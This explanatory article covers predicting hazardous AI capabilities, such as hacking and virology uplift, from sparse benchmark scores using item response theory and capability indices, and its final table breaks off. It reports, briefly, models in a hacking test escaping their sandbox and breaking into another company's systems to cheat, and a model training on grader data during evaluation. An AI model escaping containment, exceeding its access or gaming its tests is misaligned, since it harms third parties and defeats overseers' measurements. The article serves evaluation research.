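# Predicting dangerous AI capabilities from sparse test results across model scales

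## Predicting a dangerous capability before testing for it

Capability prediction means estimating what an AI model can do without testing that ability directly. It mostly concerns large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then practise on tasks until they can answer questions, write code and operate other software. A new model is usually better than its predecessor at many things, some of them dangerous. Developers and governments want to identify the dangerous ones early because safeguards take time to build.

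One family of methods comes from educational testing. A teacher who knows a pupil's marks in algebra and physics can make a fair guess at the pupil's chemistry mark. For AI models, analysts use the available test results to infer a few latent traits, which are hidden quantities, such as general ability, that can be seen only through patterns in the results. They then use these traits to estimate results that nobody has measured. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the available tests are related to the missing one, and for dangerous abilities that relationship is often uncertain.

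### Hazardous and untrained capabilities

A hazardous capability is one that could enable severe harm, such as developing working software exploits or helping to make a biological weapon. How much harm it enables depends partly on who has the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful capabilities by what a model adds to a user's ability to do damage. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a person without centrifuges, but a state that already has nuclear engineers and facilities may get more out of the same model.

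Developers build this dependence into their definitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. The higher one concerns teams backed by experts and weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model crossed the lower threshold and concluded that it fell short of the higher. So a forecast that a model will be "dangerous in biology" can be checked only if it specifies an actor and an outcome or, more practically, a test and a score that stand in for them.

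An untrained capability is an ability that a model gains from training meant to teach it something else. The hacking skill of Mythos Preview is a recent example. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. This is perhaps unsurprising, since writing an exploit is a kind of programming, but a list of Anthropic's training goals would not have included hacking.

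An "untrained" capability here is one the developer did not set out to teach. A finished model can have such capabilities, and a test will find them if someone thinks to run it. A model that has not yet been trained cannot be tested, even for capabilities the developer plans to teach it. Often the capability and the model are both untrained, so the forecaster has no model to test and no training goal to use as evidence.

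### What a direct test involves

Testers mostly use three methods. In an automated test, the model attempts a set of tasks and a program or another model grades the results. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful it was. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with and without the model, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of novices simulating the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without.

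*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses test results to decide whether a model needs special safeguards. The company defines a threshold at which misuse could occur and maps it to a score on a set of tasks. A low score supports the argument that the model lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards. The company also schedules its preparation of safeguards based on when it expects a model to reach the threshold.

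Almost all of these are proxy tests, meaning safer or easier tasks that stand in for the harmful act. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. It began by asking a chatbot questions, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. It now also runs simulated multi-step attacks on whole networks. Each new kind of test was closer to a real attack and took more work to build and run.

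The biology tests of Mythos Preview show how much labour testing for a dangerous capability can take. For one uplift trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Each had 16 hours. Graders applied a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. In a second trial, ten more biologists had up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic scenario using Mythos Preview. The 22 participants who used the model could have spent a total of 352 hours before grading began. Over a dozen experts also red-teamed the model separately.

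Work that takes that long is hard to fit into a release schedule. Anthropic ran the red teaming and the uplift trials on an earlier snapshot of the model, a copy saved partway through training. The company then compared the snapshots' scores on automated tests to argue that the results held for the released version. This was already a small prediction, because it inferred the results of the slower tests from the automated ones.

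Testing models' hacking abilities can also be dangerous. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking test had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their isolated environment. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

Many test results do not exist or are not available outside the company. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers in early 2025, Meta had publicly described its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in only one sentence, and the document accompanying DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluation. Other results are missing because the tests have become too easy. Anthropic's 2026 report omitted the chemical and biological tests on which an earlier model had already scored near the top, because they could no longer distinguish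 one model from the next. Even a complete set of current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference. It calls for efficient ways to infer abilities that are hard to bring out in a laboratory.

### Three prediction tasks

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, called items, scored in a fixed way so that results from different models are comparable. In a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns, most cells are empty. The numbers below are invented percentages.

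| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Hacking puzzles | Network attack | Virology protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2024) | 35 | | 41 | 10 | | |
| B (2024) | | 48 | 52 | | | |
| C (2025, same family as A) | 58 | | | 31 | 5 | |
| D (2025) | | 66 | | **Task 1** | 12 | |
| E (new) | 81 | 77 | | **Task 2** | | |
| F (planned) | | | | **Task 3** | | |

Task 1 is to fill in a missing score for a tested model. Model D has a score on only one of the two hacking tests. The analyst estimates the other from D's existing results and those of the other models, relying most on Model C, the only model with scores on both tests.

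Task 2 is to predict a dangerous capability of a new model from its ordinary benchmark scores. Nobody has yet tested model E for dangerous capabilities. The analyst knows that it is good at mathematics and coding, and has to judge from older models which dangerous capabilities usually accompany those skills.

Task 3 is to make the same prediction for Model F, a larger model that does not exist yet and so has no scores. The analyst may know its planned training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training will use) and its model family (the group of models that one developer builds in much the same way at different sizes or dates).

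Real tables look much like this one but are larger. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines results from about fifteen hacking and security benchmarks, gathered from government charts, developers' reports, public leaderboards and private correspondence. Some cells stayed empty for trivial reasons. The AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, but not how far it got on average, which was the figure Epoch AI needed. OpenAI had changed the setup of its capture-the-flag test between model generations, which split the results into two sets. Anthropic maintains a much bigger table, with roughly 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It estimates a single ability score for each model from the available results, using item response theory, a family of statistical models that later sections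 explain. The error bars are wider for models with fewer results.

All three tasks depend on correlations between test scores. Two scores correlate when models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. A strong correlation among past models is useful evidence, but it can weaken when a developer starts to train directly for one of the two skills.

Analysts check a prediction method by comparing its predictions with held-out data, which are results they did not use to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this check to choose between a straight line and various curves as descriptions of progress. The held-out data should match the task. Analysts must hold out scattered cells for Task 1, every hazardous result of some models for Task 2, and all results of the largest or latest models for Task 3. A method can fill scattered gaps very well and still fail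 on the next generation, because a gap in the middle of the table has known results on every side, while a future model has them on only one.

### The chain of inference

Predicting a dangerous capability from known test results can involve three relations. The first is between a model's answers and its ability, which the analyst estimates from the items the model got right and wrong. The second describes how ability grows with training compute and model size. The third is between ability and the dangerous capability. Tasks 1 and 2 don't need the second relation, because the model already exists and has answered at least some items. Task 3 needs all three, because the analyst knows only the planned model's scale and has to estimate the relations from older models' answers.

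Testing errors can make a model's answers a poor measure of its ability. Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, while poor prompting or missing tools make it look weaker. During its tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic caught the model training a forecasting program on the data that the grader was going to use, and excluded the affected runs. The company also found a bug that had restricted some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. Scores can mislead, too, when people attribute them to the wrong version of a model. Epoch AI found that some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were looking at results from an early checkpoint rather than the much stronger version that partners received. Even answers free of these errors are uninformative if the questions are too easy. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's table are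 below Mythos Preview's level, which makes the estimate of its ability more uncertain.

The link between trait and scale breaks when the measure of scale leaves out something that matters. In the first main stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its remaining error is the pretraining loss. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on loss would have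 given o3 about the same score as GPT-4o, 22 points too low.

When a forecast misses, it is not always clear which step in it was wrong. When Epoch AI combined its security benchmarks into one index, Mythos Preview came out about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so anyone extending that trend would have expected this level of skill too late. But the index covers only security tasks, so on its own it cannot show whether general ability jumped or hacking skill rose by more than general ability explains.

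The second kind of error occurs in the link from trait to dangerous capability. Mythos Preview was generally much stronger than its predecessors, yet it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. In the virus-protocol trials, biologists who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Anthropic notes that the earlier group had four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group the difference may mean little. Still, a method that assumed steady progress from one model to the next would have predicted the wrong order.

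Any difference between the proxy test and the harm itself also adds error to this last link. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, access to AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-step procedure. Even a perfect forecast of protocol scores would have been a poor guide to the results of the laboratory trial.

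## How item response theory estimates ability from single answers

The simplest measure of a model's ability is the share of items it gets right. This works if every model answers the same items, but it can mislead when many results are missing, because a model that solved 60% of a hard set may be stronger than one that solved 80% of an easy set. Item response theory (IRT) handles this by estimating each test-taker's ability together with each item's properties, such as difficulty. Analysts can then use the difficulty estimates to compare two models that have no item in common.

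Frederic Lord, a researcher at the US Educational Testing Service, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch independently developed item response theory in the 1950s and 1960s. Early versions used the cumulative normal curve, which required a lot of computation for the computers of the time. In 1968 the statistician Allan Birnbaum set out a version based on the logistic curve, which gives almost the same probabilities with simpler arithmetic. Testing organisations adopted the methods widely from the late 1970s and now use them for graduate admission exams such as the GRE.

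### The logistic formulas

The one-parameter logistic model (1PL), usually identified with Rasch, gives the probability P that a test-taker solves an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. If the two are equal, P is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, P is 73%, and if it is three units higher, P is 95%.

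The two-parameter model (2PL) adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability near the item's difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty solves it 62% of the time if *a* is 0.5, and 88% of the time if *a* is 2. An ambiguous question tends to have low discrimination, because strong models miss it nearly as often as weak ones.

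The three-parameter model (3PL) allows for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new symbol c is the success rate of a very weak test-taker, about 0.25 on a question with four options. With c at 0.25, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time. Difficulty marks the 50% point only when there is no guessing. Some analysts add a fourth parameter, a ceiling below 100% for faulty questions that even the best test-takers sometimes miss.

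The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts usually set the average ability of the models they are studying to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 2 means two standard deviations above that group's average. The same model would get a different number in a different group.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests which formula suits AI models by fitting several to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, most of which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so the 1PL, which assumes all items discriminate equally, fitted badly. Adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark by one standard criterion and on none by a stricter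 one. But guessing hardly arises when a model writes a free reply, and it might matter a good deal on a multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge.

Under the 2PL, a model's estimated ability also depends on which items it solves. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. "Ability" here is a quantity that the formula defines, and it can rank models differently from the raw score.

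All of these formulas assume that a single trait drives success, which may be wrong. They also assume local independence, meaning that once a test-taker's ability is known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Ten questions about the same virus would probably break that assumption, since a model trained on the right paper could answer them all.

### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts four items with difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with discrimination 1.5. It solves the first three and fails the last. To estimate its ability, an analyst calculates how probable this exact set of answers would be at different values of θ. Assuming local independence, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the four answers, using 1 − P for the failed item. The product is 7% if θ is 0, 32% if θ is 1 and 17% if θ is 3. It peaks at 41% when θ is about 1.65, which is the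 maximum-likelihood estimate.

| Difficulty | Answer | Chance of success at θ = 1.65 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | right | 98% | 0.04 |
| 0 | right | 92% | 0.16 |
| 1 | right | 73% | 0.45 |
| 2 | wrong | 37% | 0.53 |

The four chances of success add up to 3, the number of items the model solved. At the peak, this sum always equals the number solved if the items share one discrimination. A model that failed the easiest item and solved the other three would therefore also get an estimate of 1.65, although that pattern is 90 times less likely under the formula. If discriminations differ, each answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination. A model that solved all four items would have no finite estimate, because the product would keep rising with θ.

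The last column of the table gives the Fisher information, which measures how much each item helps to pin down the ability. In the 2PL it is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item gives the most information when the model has an even chance of solving it. The easiest item adds almost nothing here, since nearly any model near this level would have solved it. The test information is the sum over all items, 1.18 in this case, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by its square root:

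SE = 1 / √1.18 ≈ 0.92

That is a large error on a scale where the whole group of models has a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the analyst wants to predict success on a hazardous item that nobody has run, with difficulty 4 and the same discrimination of 1.5. Putting θ = 1.65 into the formula gives about a 3% chance. The chance is 0.7% one standard error lower, at θ = 0.73, and 10% one standard error higher, at θ = 2.57. A 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 31%, and someone deciding whether to build safeguards might choose very differently at each end.

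The range is wide because the hazardous item is much harder than anything the model has solved. A shift of one standard error in the ability estimate multiplies or divides the odds of success by about four. Adding about 18 items with the same discrimination, and with difficulty matched to the model's ability, would reduce the standard error to 0.3 and narrow the one-standard-error range to between 1.8% and 4.4%.

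But this assumes the analyst knows the hazardous item's properties exactly. The estimate would be 12% if the item's difficulty were 3, and 9% if its discrimination were 1. More answers to easy items would not correct an error in either value. If the item were a multiple-choice question with four options, the expected success rate would be 27%, but nearly all of that would come from guessing, so it would be little evidence of whether the model could do the harmful task.

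### AI models as test-takers

In practice, analysts also have to estimate the items' properties from the answers of a calibration group. They can choose the abilities and item parameters that jointly make the observed answers most probable, but the errors in the item estimates then don't vanish however many models join the group, as *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) explains. This happens because every added model brings another unknown ability. One remedy is marginal maximum likelihood, which assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over it to estimate the items. It then estimates individual abilities.

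A school exam may have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions, whereas AI data usually cover few models and many questions. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), for example, analysed 12 models and 29,309 items. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) confirmed by simulation that errors in item parameters shrink with the square root of the number of models, while errors in abilities shrink with the square root of the number of items. A long benchmark can therefore measure a model's ability quite precisely while leaving the difficulty of each question uncertain. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but does not increase the number of models.

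This is the reverse of what hazard prediction needs, since the forecast depends on the properties of one item. If abilities were normally distributed, more than 99% of the calibration group would fail the hazardous item in the example. In a group of 100 models, there would be roughly even odds that none had solved it. The data would then show only that the item was hard, and the value of 4 would be little better than a guess.

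The models in a calibration group are also often related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* used 1,000 entries of model answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Those entries contained 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Takayama and Shimizu found that, on one MMLU subject in an earlier public leaderboard's results, models derived from those of the French company Mistral got different ability estimates from other models with similar average scores. A hundred related models therefore provide much less information about an item than a hundred unrelated models would.

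The third difference is the spread of abilities. A leaderboard may include many small open models and only a few strong ones, and *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that model abilities do not always follow a normal distribution. Assuming normality affects ability estimates most when there are few answers, and only slightly when there are hundreds. If the analyst in the worked example assumed beforehand that abilities were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability would drop from 1.65 to 0.92, and the chance of success on the hazardous item from 3% to 1%. A frontier model is an outlier almost by definition, so an assumption that pulls estimates towards the average will tend to make it look less capable.

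*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies on their computing demands and on the reliability of the rankings, predicted scores and item parameters they produce. Nobody knows the true abilities of real models, so the comparison uses simulated answers, for which the true abilities are known. The simulations cover 18,000 conditions under three common IRT models, with item parameters and ability distributions derived from six widely used benchmarks.

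| Tool | How it works |
|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Averages over an assumed distribution of abilities to estimate the items |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws a long series of plausible values for all the abilities and item parameters, and summarises them |
| Variational inference | Approximates the range of plausible values with a simpler distribution, which is faster to compute |
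| Neural pseudo-Siamese estimator | Trains one neural network to give each model's ability and another to give each item's parameters, so that together they predict the answers |

Classical estimators sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators could handle them, but gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. This is a problem for AI testing, where analysts turn to scalable estimators because there are thousands of items, but the shortage of models makes those estimators least reliable. The number of models needed for reliable estimates therefore depends on the estimator, the distribution of abilities, and whether the analyst wants a ranking or the parameters of individual items.

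Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly split their models into two halves, of at most 96 models each, and fitted the 2PL to both. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same items' discrimination in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on the refusal benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, a similar benchmark. This drop is partly due to chance. If all the weaker models in a small group happen to fail an item and all the stronger ones solve it, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. When the researchers added prior assumptions that discouraged extreme values, the items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

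*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* fitted two random groups of 500 models separately, and the two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.992. That is very good agreement, though difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination. Both groups also drew on the same model families, so the result does not show that the difficulties would hold for a new kind of model. The study used variational inference, and two fits made with the same tool can share the same error. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), a popular variational program, py-irt, was much less accurate than the alternatives, and the researchers left it out of their work on real benchmarks.

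Among 12 models, Mandujano Reyes found that only 2 of the 66 possible pairs could be ranked with 95% confidence. This is surprising because, by the standard-error formula, tens of thousands of answers should separate most pairs whose abilities differ noticeably, at least if the item parameters are right. The overlap between the ability estimates may be partly due to the method, which approximates the uncertainty in the last layer of a neural network. Even so, a leaderboard that lists twelve ranks without error bars implies more certainty than anyone has verified.

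### Choosing the next question

The information formula also suggests a way to test with fewer questions. An item is most useful when the model has an even chance of solving it, so easy questions reveal little about a strong model. Computerised adaptive tests for people have long chosen each question based on the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models.

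Fluid Benchmarking uses a 2PL fitted to the answers of 102 models on each of six standard benchmarks. To test a new model, it gives one item, updates the ability estimate after the answer, and then picks the remaining item that provides the most information at that estimate. It repeats this until it has given a set number of items. After the four answers in the worked example, it would look for a steep item with a difficulty near 1.65. It would pass over the hazardous item of difficulty 4, which would provide only a ninth as much information as an equally steep item at the model's estimated level.

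Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on checkpoints saved during the training of six models. One of their measures closely resembles predicting a missing test result. They used a model's estimated rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on a second benchmark meant to test the same skill, and recorded how many places the prediction was off.

| Method | Error with 10 items | Error with 100 items | Error with 500 items |
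|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

With 10 items, the adaptive method halved the error, reducing it by ten places. About six places of that reduction came from replacing accuracy with an IRT ability estimate, and the rest came from choosing the items well. With 500 items, the choice of items hardly mattered. The prediction was still off by about eight places, and better item selection is unlikely to remove that error because the two benchmarks do not measure exactly the same thing.

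Choosing items adaptively had a larger effect on noise. A training curve should rise fairly smoothly, and with 10 items, adaptive scores fluctuated between successive checkpoints only about a third as much as plain accuracy on random items. The number of items needed for a given precision also changed during training. For one model on one benchmark, it rose from about 20 early on to over 80 midway.

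The method cannot rank the difficulty of items that every calibration model failed, which limits its use in forecasting dangerous abilities. The fit gives these items effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the old ones will soon reach them, and the program then cannot distinguish a slightly harder item from a vastly harder one. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with newer models, but for a capability that no model has yet shown, there are no newer results to refit with.

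### Item response theory on safety benchmarks

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. Five deal with harmful requests, hostile prompts or safety questions. The sixth, WMDP-Bio, is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help with bioweapons. The researchers counted a correct answer on it as unsafe, so a high "safety ability" on this test means that the model knows less of this biology.

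In each round they set aside 10 models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and tested the 10 on a limited number of items. They then compared the resulting ranking with the full-benchmark ranking by rank correlation, where 1 means identical order. The table gives the number of adaptive items needed for a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation reached with the same number of random items scored in the ordinary way.

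| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

The saving on AIR-Bench is 99.9%, though the abstract that Spagliardi and colleagues submitted to ICML had put it at 99.7%. The gains vary widely between benchmarks. On HarmBench, random items did slightly better than adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, the adaptive method reached only 0.82 with 3,000 items, while about 556 random items were enough for 0.90. Adaptive choice helps most when a few items have much higher discrimination than the rest, but SafetyBench has such items too, so this can't fully explain the differences.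 SafetyBench also had only 29 models, and if its item parameters were inaccurate, the program would have used bad information to choose items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got a better result on HarmBench. With about ten adaptively chosen items, they estimated scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18–34% less error than with ten random items. Their result could differ because they had more than twice as many models, or because they measured error in the scores rather than in the ranking. With 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection on five of their eight benchmarks.

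IRT also separates models whose raw scores are close together. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of that spread is probably real, but the estimates at the top of the scale are the least certain, because each item provides little information about a model that passes nearly all of them.

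WMDP-Bio is the benchmark in this group closest to a hazardous capability, and its 78 items are few enough that a developer could run them on every checkpoint of a model in training. However, the items reproduce a ranking on WMDP-Bio itself, and nobody used them to predict performance on a different biological task. The item parameters came from 19 of the 29 models. The other 10, used for testing, were drawn at random from the same collection, which is an easier test than predicting the next generation. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters depend on the models used to estimate them and are not fixed properties of the questions.

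The fixed short tests built for reuse across models left out items on which practically all models had given the same result, because such items are useless for ranking those models. On WMDP-Bio, though, this rule would remove any question that no current model could answer, and a more dangerous successor might first stand out on those questions.

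## Combining scattered benchmark results on one scale

Item response theory requires a record of which questions each model got right, and developers rarely publish one. They usually publish one number per benchmark, such as 71% on a science test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the two-parameter model to these numbers by treating a whole benchmark as a single item with partial credit:

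score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function used in the item formulas, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope corresponds to an item's discrimination and depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability.

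The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale for models from many developers. A drawback of working with averages is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice in the fit, without adding any new answers.

### Comparing models that share no test

Suppose model A took only test 1 and scored 60%, model Z took only test 2 and scored 40%, and model M took both, scoring 80% on test 1 and 20% on test 2. Suppose also that both tests have a slope of 1.

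The logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns a score p back into the gap between capability and difficulty. On test 1 the gap is 0.41 for A and 1.39 for M, so M is 0.98 more capable than A. On test 2 the gap is −1.39 for M and −0.41 for Z, so Z is 0.98 more capable than M. Z is therefore 1.96 more capable than A, although they never took the same test. The same arithmetic fills in A's missing score on test 2, which should be about 9%.

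The comparison between A and Z depends entirely on M. If M had seen some of test 1's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 70%, Z's real lead over A would be 1.42. With only one linking model, an analyst also has to assume the slopes, because estimating them requires several models with results on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

### From 1,324 scores to one scale

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, using a consistent method. The other scores came from outside sources, where prompts and tools often differ between models. The researchers dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

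The fit estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. After two of these values are fixed, 253 unknowns remain, about one for every five scores. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The researchers added regularisation, a small penalty on large values, to discourage extreme estimates where there is little data.

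The scores alone do not determine the scale, so two of the values must be fixed. The zero point is arbitrary, as in the item formulas. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, has 2.65. The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 a year.

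In 2026, Epoch AI switched to fitting the index with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the switch. The new version requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to one. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores have no error bars because they are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

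### How closely the scale matches known scores

Ho and colleagues measured the fit on each benchmark using R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula explains. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. That is good for a formula with one number per model, but it doesn't show how well the formula would forecast new scores, because the researchers had already used these scores to set the parameters.

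The researchers also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the scores at a time and predicts them from the rest. This tests only how well the method fills scattered gaps. The reported mean squared error of 0.0098 corresponds to a typical miss of about ten percentage points. A clipped straight line did about as well as the logistic curve.

Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than it predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. This suggests that a single number leaves out at least one other trait. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly on virology could therefore be dangerous even if its ECI were unremarkable.

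Ho and colleagues say their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower end of the curve, where difficulty hardly affects the predicted score. With a slope of 2, raising the difficulty from 5 to 6 lowers the prediction for a model at GPT-5's level from 0.9% to 0.1%. The fit misses other scores by ten points, so exaggerating a difficulty barely makes it worse. Cybench, the only hacking benchmark among the 38, had mostly low scores.

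### Predicting a score nobody has measured

To predict a missing score, the analyst puts the three estimates into the formula. Take a model with C = 2.65 and an invented benchmark with D = 3.0 and α = 2:

σ(2 × (2.65 − 3.0)) = σ(−0.7) ≈ 33%

If the capability estimate is off by 0.2 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the frontier, the prediction ranges from 25% to 43%. An error that large is a rather pessimistic assumption for a well-tested model. Epoch AI put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, which converts to an error of roughly 0.1 on the scale used here.

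The prediction also depends on the benchmark's slope, α. With the same C and D, it is 41% if α is 1 and 20% if α is 4. Individual scores scatter around the curve too. Epoch AI's current model includes a separate noise level for each benchmark. At a typical level, scores vary around an expected 33% with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, even if C, D and α are exactly right.

For a dangerous capability, the slope also determines how much warning the scores give. Epoch AI's methodology page compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI:

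| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose at a rate of 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the best models would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. A developer that starts preparing safeguards when a model reaches 20% on a test of a dangerous capability would have much less time if scores on that test rose as quickly as those on ARC-AGI.

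### A hazardous test that no model has passed

The formula is least informative when every model so far has failed. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.65 and solves none of the 50 tasks in a new test of exploit development. The table shows three invented versions of the test that fit this result about equally well. Their slopes are within the range found in real benchmarks, and the later columns assume that capability keeps rising by 0.55 a year.

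| Difficulty and slope | Expected score now (C = 2.65) | One year later (C = 3.20) | Two years later (C = 3.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
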